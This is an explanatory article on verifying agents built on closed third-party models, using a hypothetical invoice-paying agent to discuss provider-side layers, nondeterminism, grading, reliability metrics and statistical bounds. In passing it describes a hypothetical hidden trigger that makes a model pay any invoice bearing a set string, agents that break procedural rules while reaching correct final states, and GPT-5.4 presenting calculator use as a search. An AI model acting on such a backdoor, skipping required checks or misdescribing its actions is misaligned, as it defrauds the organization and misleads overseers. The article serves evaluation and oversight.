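# How organizations can verify the behavior of agents built on models they cannot inspect

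## What an organization can and cannot see of a third-party model

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and control software so that it can take actions over several steps. The model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Many organizations that run agents do not own the model inside them. Their software sends text through an application programming interface (API) to the model's provider, a company that keeps the weights on its own machines and sends back the model's output. The organization that builds or runs the agent is called the integrator.

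An organization that builds an agent on a third-party model is answerable for behavior whose source it cannot inspect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this an information asymmetry: the customer sees the queries and answers, but only the provider knows what produced the answers. Verification from outside therefore has to rely on what the customer sends and receives.

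A hypothetical company rents a model and uses it to run an agent that handles 2,000 supplier invoices a day. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order, and either pays the invoice or passes it to a clerk. It may pay up to $5,000 per invoice without approval, so in the worst case it could pay out $10 million a day without human review. An error on one invoice in a thousand would mean two mishandled invoices a day.

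### The path of one request

When an invoice arrives, the company's software assembles a request containing standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools the model may call, the text of the invoice, some settings, and the name of the model. The company controls all of this except the invoice text, which a supplier wrote.

The request may then pass through a reseller such as OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models. A reseller can choose which provider handles a request, and the route can affect the result even when the model's name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that by September 2025, GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter had begun to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output, while OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

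The provider's router picks the servers that process a request, and the provider may also add its own instructions. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date over the API and got the right one, which the model could not have learned in training. GPT-5 still gave the right date when Willison supplied a custom system prompt, so something else was supplying it. Providers sometimes disclose such additions. Anthropic documented in 2025 that any request with tools gets an extra system prompt, which is 313 or 346 tokens long on Claude Opus 4.1. The invoice agent uses tools, so on that model it would always have run with instructions its owner did not write.

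Filters can act before, during or after the model's work. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, safety classifiers on several current Claude models can decline a request, and the refusal arrives as a successful response with a special stop reason, so software that checks only for error codes would miss it. Anthropic warns that benign security work can trigger the cybersecurity classifier, so an invoice for penetration-testing software could conceivably do so. The integrator can opt in to having another model answer declined requests. The response then names the model that answered, and for about an hour the rest of that conversation may go straight to the substitute. OpenAI may hold back a streamed response while it runs additional checks, and stop the request if they fail. Organizations may not be notified of such interventions. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a period when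 OpenAI was rerouting some flagged requests away from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but only the newest test version of one client displayed a message about it.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but the integrator often gets only a summary of it or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) explain that the API for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, omits the reasoning text unless the integrator asks for a summary. Asking the model to copy its reasoning into the answer can trigger a refusal.

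The invoice company receives text or a structured tool call from the model, such as "pay invoice 4471, $1,280". Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which the integrator's application executes, from server tools such as web search, which Anthropic executes. Payment is a client tool, so the model can only request it. The company's own code moves the money, so the company can record every payment and block any of them.

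| Layer | The integrator's position |
|---|---|
| System prompt, tool list, settings, model name | Controls |
| Invoice text | Sees in full, but a supplier writes it |
| Reseller, if any | Chooses whether to use one; sees what the reseller reports |
| Provider's router and hardware | Cannot see |
| Provider's added instructions | Cannot see, except through disclosure or inference |
| Provider's filters | Sees some refusals and reroutings |
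| Weights and internal computation | Cannot see |
| Reasoning text | Sees a summary, the full text or nothing, depending on the endpoint |
| Answers and requests for client tools | Sees in full |
| Execution of client tools, including payment | Controls |

### What a model name promises

An endpoint is a named address through which a provider serves a model. Some names are aliases, which providers redirect to newer models over time. Google offers an alias that always points to its latest stable Gemini model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests to gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. A pinned version is a name that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model.

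An integrator has to look up whether a model name is an alias or pinned to one snapshot, because pinned names no longer always carry a date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is pinned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single snapshot of that model, under the undated name gpt-6-astra.

Pinning a model ID also does not fix every component that affects behavior. Anthropic commits to not changing the weights and configuration behind a model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. A pin works only until the model is retired. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which gave anyone who had pinned it two months to test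 a replacement and switch.

### Levels of access

How much an integrator can check depends on what the provider discloses. At minimum, the integrator sees only the model's text output. The provider can also return log probabilities (logprobs), which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to several possible next tokens. Documents about training, safeguards and test results also provide evidence, but the integrator has to trust whoever wrote them. With full access, the integrator can also inspect the model's weights and internal computation.

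*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the common names for these levels in a scheme meant for outside evaluators. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds partial signals such as logprobs and, in this scheme, fuller documents and the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights. An ordinary customer of a closed model has black-box access, sometimes with logprobs.

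Logprobs are valuable because they contain information that the text of an answer leaves out. Suppose the invoice agent's model answers "pay" with probability 0.98 one week and 0.55 the next. An organization that samples one answer each week will probably get "pay" both times, but if it also records the logprob of "pay", it will see a drop from −0.02 to −0.60.

Most endpoints do not return logprobs. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter in 2025, 710 answered and 164 of those, or 23%, supplied logprobs on request, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each position. Access to logprobs from the leading closed models has since narrowed. J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, and was told that Google's 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. OpenAI's interface still has the option,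 but GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", according to a post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Anthropic offered none when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. Models with downloadable weights are more likely to provide them. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found up to 20 logprobs per token documented for DeepSeek's API and for hosted versions of Kimi and GLM, with a warning that some reasoning endpoints may restrict them. An integrator that wants one of the strongest closed models will therefore probably have only the text output to work with.

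### Why identical requests get different answers

The invoice company can send the same invoice to the same endpoint twice and get two different answers, though the provider has changed nothing. Part of the reason is deliberate. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, and the serving software then draws the next token at random. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of drawing token *i* is

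$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the software is choosing between only two tokens, "pay" with a score of 2 and "hold" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "pay" 73% of the time. At 0.5, it picks "pay" 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, it picks "pay" almost always. Integrators who want repeatable answers therefore set the temperature to zero where they can, but on Claude Haiku 5.5 a request that sets the temperature at all can return an error.

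Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs, because the scores vary between requests. Computers round the results of arithmetic on decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it does the sums. One customer's scores therefore depend on what other customers are sending, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain, drawing on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the returned logprobs fluctuated around a steady average.

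Such noise is usually too small to change the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can determine which one is chosen. Near-ties are easy to find. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent very short prompts to 131 commercial endpoints at temperature zero, three times each. On 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt produced different answers. Agents can magnify the effect. If one word in the second step changes from "match" to "mismatch", the third step calls a different tool and the invoice goes to a clerk.

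One changed answer is weak evidence that anything has changed at the provider. The integrator has to use statistics to compare how often each kind of answer occurs over many runs.

### Telling a change from chance

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favors heads. The null hypothesis is the default explanation, that the coin is fair and any surplus of heads is luck. Before starting, the tester decides to flip the coin 20 times and conclude that it favors heads if 15 or more flips land heads. A fair coin produces 15 or more heads in about 2.1% of such trials. This is the test's false alarm rate, which statisticians also call its significance level.

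The tester flips the coin 20 times and gets 16 heads. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, and here it is 0.6%. It is not the probability that the coin is fair. That also depends on how common crooked coins are, which the 20 flips don't measure.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. People tend to forget it, though it is often the number that matters most to an integrator. The table gives the power for two biased coins, first under the 20-flip rule and then under a longer test that flags a coin at 59 or more heads in 100 flips.

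| Test | False alarm rate | Power if heads comes up 70% of the time | Power if heads comes up 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flips, alarm at 15 heads | 2.1% | 42% | 13% |
| 100 flips, alarm at 59 heads | 4.4% | 99% | 62% |

A test of 20 flips will miss a badly biased coin more often than not. A report that a test found no problem is nearly useless unless it also states how large a problem the test could have detected.

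Hypothesis testing also applies to a served model. Cai and colleagues, for instance, take as their null hypothesis that the endpoint's answers to any prompt follow the same distribution as the advertised model's. A false alarm then means accusing an honest provider, and a test with too little power can miss a substitution.

### Five questions that need different evidence

When an organization asks whether its agent "still works," it may mean any of five questions, and the answer to one may not help answer another.

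To decide whether the agent's behavior is acceptable, the company compares it with a written standard. If the invoice agent has paid one duplicate in every 500 invoices since launch, its behavior hasn't changed, but the company may still find four duplicate payments a day intolerable.

The company runs an old and a new version on the same tasks to find out whether the behavior has got worse. This comparison doesn't show whether the new version is good enough, since a worse version may still be acceptable and a better one may still be inadequate.

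An organization can check whether a service has changed by comparing the endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. This comparison does not measure quality. For example, a provider might replace a safety classifier that no invoice ever triggers. A sensitive enough test on other inputs would detect the change, but the accounts department would see no difference in how its invoices are processed.

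To check that an endpoint serves the model it asked for, a company needs an outside reference, such as a copy of the model that it runs itself or gets from a provider it trusts. Comparing the endpoint with its own history is not enough, because an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the first day will look stable. If the model is closed, the company may be unable to obtain a reference.

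A model could have a hidden trigger, an input feature that is rare or absent in tests and makes the model behave differently. For example, it might handle every test invoice correctly but pay any invoice, genuine or not, that has a particular string in its reference line. Even the right model, unchanged since launch and with excellent scores, could have such a trigger. More test invoices of the usual kind would not reveal it, because none of them would contain the string.

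## Deciding what counts as acceptable behavior

A behavioral specification is a written, checkable statement of what an agent must do and must never do. For example, "The agent never pays an invoice before looking up the purchase order" can be checked by looking at the order of the two steps in the record of a run. "The agent handles invoices carefully" is too vague, because two clerks could read the same record and disagree about whether the agent passed.

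Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Their definition of failure covers unacceptable processes, such as unauthorized actions and privacy breaches, as well as wrong outcomes. They suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's: which tools it may use, what it may not do, when it must stop or ask for help, and which actions need a person's confirmation. A short specification for the invoice agent might look like this:

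| Kind of clause | Clause | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Required end state | Every invoice ends up either paid in full or in a clerk's queue | Ledger and queue |
| Required end state | Every payment matches an open purchase order in supplier, amount and currency | Ledger and purchase orders |
| Forbidden action | Paying before looking up the purchase order | Sequence of tool calls |
| Forbidden action | Splitting an invoice to stay under the $5,000 limit | Payment requests |
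| Forbidden action | Paying into a bank account that is missing from the supplier's record | Payment requests and supplier record |
| Hand to a clerk | Any invoice over $5,000 | Queue |
| Hand to a clerk | Any invoice with no matching order, or with a different amount | Queue |
| Hand to a clerk | Any invoice with the same supplier and number as an earlier one | Queue and ledger |

The company also has to decide how much failure it will tolerate. It might accept one wrong payment in 1,000 invoices but no payments to unlisted accounts. It needs to limit the agent's caution too. Pan and colleagues sensibly count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person, but an agent that sent all 2,000 invoices to clerks would violate nothing in the table. A further clause could require the agent to pay at least 95% of the invoices that qualify.

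A benchmark score can't replace the specification. Someone else chose the benchmark's tasks and defined success, and the score is usually an average over all the tasks. A high score may be a reason to try a model, but no public benchmark includes the company's rule about duplicate invoices. The provider's description of its model doesn't include that rule either, since the provider writes one description for all its customers. If the company switches models, it keeps the specification and repeats the tests because, as Pan and colleagues point out, evidence from one configuration may not hold for the next.

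### Grading when there is no single right answer

A grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether a run met the specification. Grading is easy when only one answer is right. It is harder when the agent writes a note to a clerk about a disputed invoice, because hundreds of different notes would be acceptable.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking the database after the run instead of the agent's wording. The benchmark τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, compares the final database with a reference copy, so two agents that phrase things differently but issue the same refund get the same score. But the reference can be wrong. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) identified τ-bench tasks where the database check penalized a legitimate alternative. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline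 tasks.

The grader can also check the trace, which is the record of one run's inputs, tool calls, results and outputs, in order. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) does this with assertions, which are statements that stop a test with an error if they are false. An assertion for the invoice agent could require a purchase-order lookup before any payment request. Such a check takes little computing and gives the same verdict every time on the same trace, but it can only use what the software records. If the provider returns no reasoning text, the company can't check a clause such as "the agent considers whether the supplier is genuine", and should rewrite it as an action the agent must take.

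Metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the result should respond to a known change in the input, help when nobody knows the right answer. The clerks may disagree about whether to pay a strange invoice, but they can agree that writing the date as "5 December 2026" instead of "2026-12-05" shouldn't affect the decision. Other relations require the decision to change. If the total on both the invoice and its order rises from $4,900 to $5,100, the agent must call a clerk instead of paying.

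Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They had a model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, and separately changed field names and data formats in the agents' tools. Most models coped well with the new formats, but paraphrasing caused pronounced drops in several models' accuracy on open-ended tasks. Their score divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, capped at 1. This can hide large changes in which tasks an agent passes, because the score is still 1 if paraphrasing turns ten passes into failures and ten failures into passes.

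An integrator would learn more by comparing the agent's decisions on each invoice and its reformatted copy. It would also need to send some invoices twice unchanged, because the agent can answer identical requests differently. If 2% of decisions flip between identical copies and 7% flip after reformatting, the reformatting accounts for roughly five percentage points. This kind of comparison, called a metamorphic test, will still miss an agent that makes the same mistake on both versions.

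For free text, the company can give another language model the specification and ask it to grade the run. Model graders are fast, but as Kohl and colleagues observe, they often return a number, and someone has to choose the threshold for a pass. They can also be inconsistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) takes three independent votes from its model grader and uses the majority. The model only labels evidence, and fixed rules determine the verdict. Voting reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that all three votes share.

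When other grading methods fall short, organizations usually turn to people. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) cites a study of agents in production, most of which still depended on human evaluation. But at two minutes per invoice, grading a day's 2,000 runs would take about 67 hours. The company should therefore have people grade a sample, and use their verdicts to measure how often the automated graders are wrong.

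### What grader errors do to a failure rate

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is *f*. The grader catches a fraction *d* of the bad runs and wrongly fails a fraction *a* of the good ones. The failure rate that the company observes, *q*, is then

$$q = d f + a(1-f)$$

If an agent's true failure rate is 3%, and the grader misses 30% of bad runs but never marks a good run as bad, the observed failure rate is 0.7 × 3% = 2.1%. Out of 2,000 invoices, the agent mishandles 60, and the company learns of 42.

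If the same grader also fails 1% of good runs, the observed rate rises to 3.07%, which is very close to the true rate only because the two errors happen to cancel. Nearly a third of the reported failures are false alarms, and the grader still misses 18 bad runs a day.

A company that knows both error rates can work backward to the true failure rate:

$$f = \frac{q-a}{d-a}$$

The hard part is estimating *d*, the share of failures the grader catches. A random sample of 100 runs would contain about three failures, far too few for a useful estimate. The company can instead plant errors in good runs and count how many the grader finds.

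Sediqin and colleagues tried this on a grader that looks for answers an agent never worked out. They inserted correct answers into runs that the grader had cleared. When the inserted answer had no source in the record, the grader flagged 36 of 38 cases, missing about 5%. When a script the agent ran had written the answer, it flagged 2 of 45, missing about 96%. A single figure for *d* is therefore reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the ones the agent really makes.

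Published checks on graders often measure how many of the grader's alarms are correct. Cao and colleagues reviewed 150 of their model grader's findings by hand and confirmed 134, or 89%. This is evidence that its alarms are usually right, but it doesn't show how many bad runs the grader missed.

Agreement between graders can mislead as well. If 3% of runs are bad, a grader that passes everything will agree with a perfect human grader 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

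$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. Sediqin and colleagues had two people rate the severity of 40 false claims made by an agent, and the raters agreed on 36. Nearly all the claims were severe, so the agreement expected by chance was 86%, and kappa was only 0.29. Sediqin and colleagues think kappa understates how well the raters agreed, and they may be right. But a sample with almost no mild cases can't show whether the raters can recognize one. The company should therefore include plenty of bad runs when it tests a grader.

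### Four dimensions of reliability

Even with a perfect grader, a single failure rate leaves out things the company would want to know. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied how safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, define reliability. From those definitions they derived four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

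$$(2p-1)^2$$

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions and costs are from run to run.

Robustness is the average of three ratios, each of which is the agent's accuracy under one kind of disturbance divided by its normal accuracy. The disturbances are tool faults, format changes, and paraphrased instructions.

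Predictability depends on how well the agent can tell when it has failed. After each of *T* tasks the agent states its confidence *c<sub>i</sub>*, from 0 to 1, and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for success or 0 for failure:

$$P = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

An agent that is 90% confident it succeeded in a run that failed loses 0.81 for that run. This dimension determines whether the invoice company can safely send only low-confidence cases to a clerk.

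Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the consequences are:

$$S = 1-\Pr(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other measures would hide rare disasters. Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It weights violations by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A company that moves money should count severe violations separately.

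The experiment tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after the audit. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Recent models' stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones. Rule violations became rarer. The most common ones on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds, which is a concern for anyone building a payment agent.

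The gap between accuracy and reliability comes partly from how the two are scaled. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the best has 0.87, so reliability had much less room to rise. The least accurate agent also gets 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.85 of an agent with 80% accuracy, because it fails so consistently. These measures are informative only alongside a failure rate. The consistency figures in the original preprint are best avoided because a mistake in its formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail.

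The newest models in the tracker, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all have successors. For later models, there is at least evidence on consistency. Sediqin and colleagues analyzed public results from Terminal-Bench, where agents attempt 66 tasks on a computer's command line, five times each. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same agent also failed at least once. The figure was 13 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 of 37 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 21 of 43 for Claude Fable 5.1.

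*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Newer models succeed more often in repeated runs at the tasks within their reach, on every benchmark tested except the medical one, HealthBench. Consistency seems to be improving, but a single pass from a current model is still weak evidence that the next run will pass.

### Success over repeated runs

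An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs has a 66% chance (0.95<sup>8</sup>) of succeeding eight times in a row, assuming the runs are independent. If a company used the agent to process invoices in batches of eight, about a third of the batches would contain at least one mistake.

Many agent evaluations now report pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. Raising the average success rate to the power *k* generally gives the wrong value for pass^k because tasks differ in difficulty, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

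Suppose two invoice agents both succeed 95% of the time. Agent A has a 95% chance of success on every invoice. Agent B always succeeds on 95% of invoices and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it misreads one supplier's layout. On eight different invoices picked at random, either agent has a 66% chance of getting them all right. On the same invoice eight times, A still has a 66% chance of getting every attempt right, but B does so for 95% of invoices. B's failures are much easier to manage, because once the company has found the layout B misreads, it can send those invoices to a clerk, whereas A's next mistake could be on any invoice.

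Real agents fall in between. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs on τ-bench's retail tasks. It passed all four attempts on 58% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 39%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

To measure pass^k properly, the company runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, calculates

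$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each task, and then averages over tasks. The formula is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, it gives 50%, while the shortcut of raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59%. The shortcut is too high on average, and with few runs per task the error can be large. Extra runs also can't make up for a shortage of tasks: 20 invoices tested 100 times each are still only 20 invoices.

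### A correct payment by a forbidden route

Suppose a $1,280 invoice arrives from a familiar supplier, and the agent pays it without looking up the purchase order. The order exists, and the amount and bank account are correct. The ledger looks the same as it would after a proper run, so a grader that inspects only the final state passes the run. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) calls this equifinality, a term from the behavioral sciences that means different processes can lead to the same outcome, so the outcome can't show which one occurred.

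The run should fail because the agent broke the rule against paying before a lookup, even though nobody lost any money. The lookup is there to catch invoices that look just as familiar but have no order behind them. If one invoice in 200 is like that, and the agent skips the lookup on one invoice in ten regardless of kind, the company will make about one bad payment a day. A test with 50 genuine invoices would show no bad payments.

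Agents often break rules in runs that end in the correct final state. Cao and colleagues had a model grader examine the full traces of successful τ-bench runs by three models, and it found violations in 27% to 78% of them. When they stopped counting those runs as successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and the share of tasks it passed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%. Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% on final states and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 61%, but with violations excluded their scores fell to 16% and 27%, so a company choosing between them on final states alone would have picked the one that broke more rules.

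Misinforming a customer about a policy counted as a violation, just as an unauthorized action did, and a single violation of any severity disqualified a run. GPT-5 graded the runs, including its own. The percentages therefore don't mean that up to 78% of successes involved a forbidden action. For the invoice agent, the company would do better to record separate verdicts on the outcome and on how the agent reached it, and to report each kind of violation separately.

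A grader that required one exact sequence of steps would fail an agent for reading the supplier's record before the purchase order or looking something up twice, though neither is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues similarly let users leave similarity of actions out of the consistency score, because an agent that can take several paths may cope better with obstacles. The specification should name the steps that matter and the actions that are prohibited, and leave the rest to the agent.

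Some failures will come from problems in the specification. If the agent fetches the day's purchase orders in one request and then pays 40 invoices from that list, a check that expects a separate lookup for each invoice will report 40 violations. The clerks may decide that the list is good enough, or that it isn't because orders can be cancelled during the day. Either way, the company should rewrite the clause and regrade the old runs so that they can be compared with new ones.

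## How much a run of passed tests proves

If the company tests its invoice agent on 300 invoices and the agent handles every one correctly, its true failure rate may still be above zero. An agent that mishandles one invoice in 200 would pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time.

To find out which failure rates a clean run makes implausible, call the true rate *f*. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* that brings this probability down to 5%:

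$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing the bound in 1983.

After 300 clean tests the limit is 0.99%, which could still mean about 20 bad payments a day. To show that the agent makes fewer than one bad payment a week, or 1 in 14,000 invoices, the company needs about 42,000 clean tests. That is three weeks' worth of invoices. The same ratio holds for any target, so showing fewer than one bad payment a month takes three months' worth of clean tests.

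The 95% means that an agent whose true failure rate is at or above the limit would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the limit. A company that accepts a higher risk of error can test less. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the bound to software that controls a simulated robot, uses 90% confidence and needs about 45 clean episodes to certify a failure rate below 5%. At 95% confidence it would need 59.

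A few failures raise the requirement quickly:

| Failures found | 95% upper limit after 300 tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 42,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 66,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 88,000 |

These figures hold only if the company chose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding tests until the limit looks good enough, it will approve bad agents more than 5% of the time.

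Clean runs also become less informative as failures become rarer. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model misbehaves at a given rate with the hypothesis that it misbehaves at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean tests shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

A failure rate of 0% therefore means little without the number of tests. Zero failures in ten tests is compatible with a true failure rate of 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited developers' reports and found that even a published count can be hard to use. A figure from OpenAI came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times, so neither can be used directly as *n* in the formula.

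### What the bound takes for granted

The arithmetic is sound only if the company's test invoices are representative of real ones, the runs are independent, the grader is accurate and the agent doesn't change. For instance, if the grader misses 30% of bad runs, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean tests rises from 0.99% to about 1.4%.

Test invoices that employees make up will probably differ from the ones suppliers send. A random sample of past invoices is better, and OpenAI has tested a similar approach on its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model rewrite the last reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these counts with how often it misbehaved after release. For types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor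 of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some types, all involving disallowed content, OpenAI also had hard prompts, selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. On those types, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the hard prompts 54%. Hard prompts are useful for finding failures, but a company can't use them to estimate how often failures will happen.

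The replays' predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but some errors were much larger. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of the gap to differences between the replay software and the live service. Across all 20 types of misbehavior, the replays were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Rates also varied within a single model's deployment, often by more than they changed between models, so an agent's record on June's invoices may be a poor guide to how it will handle December's.

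Replaying is harder for agents because their tools depend on the state of the world. If the company replays a March invoice against today's ledger, the agent will find the invoice already paid and send it to a clerk. The company needs a copy of the ledger as it stood in March. It also can't test a new agent on the live payment system, since the test could cause the losses it was meant to prevent. For its coding agents, OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original run's record, a copy of the code from that time and examples of past tool responses. A model then did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

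Any change to the agent, even a repair, can also make old test results out of date. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fix can make a program. If a company rewrites the system prompt after the agent fails test 30,000, it can't simply add the earlier passes to the new agent's record.

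### Why 1,000 variants are not 1,000 tests

It is easy to make 1,000 test invoices by changing the supplier's name, the date and the amount on a single invoice. But an agent that can read the layout of one can probably read them all, and if it mishandles credit notes, none of these tests will reveal the problem.

Survey statisticians correct for such overlap with a quantity called the design effect. If the company has *N* tests in groups of *m* variants, and the results within a group have correlation *ρ*, the tests are worth roughly

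$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, the same 1,000 passes can mean very different things:

| Test set | Effective number of tests | 95% upper limit if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated invoices | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50 templates, 20 variants of each | 95 | 3.1% |
| 10 templates, 100 variants of each | 20 | 14% |
| 1 template, 1,000 variants | 2 | 78% |

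The company cannot estimate *ρ* from a run with no failures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when related questions get similar scores, but if every test passes, the formula gives a margin of zero. The company could estimate *ρ* from earlier tests with failures or, more cautiously, count each template as one test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) follows the stricter rule, treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the model's answers to them as one unit. Counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

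Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between tests can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that more failure-free runs can eventually reduce the confidence of a cautious assessor who allows for dependence between runs. If successes tend to come in long streaks, a system that isn't quite good enough would also produce a long streak.

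### Very high reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft face a harder version of the invoice company's problem. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is still 114 years.

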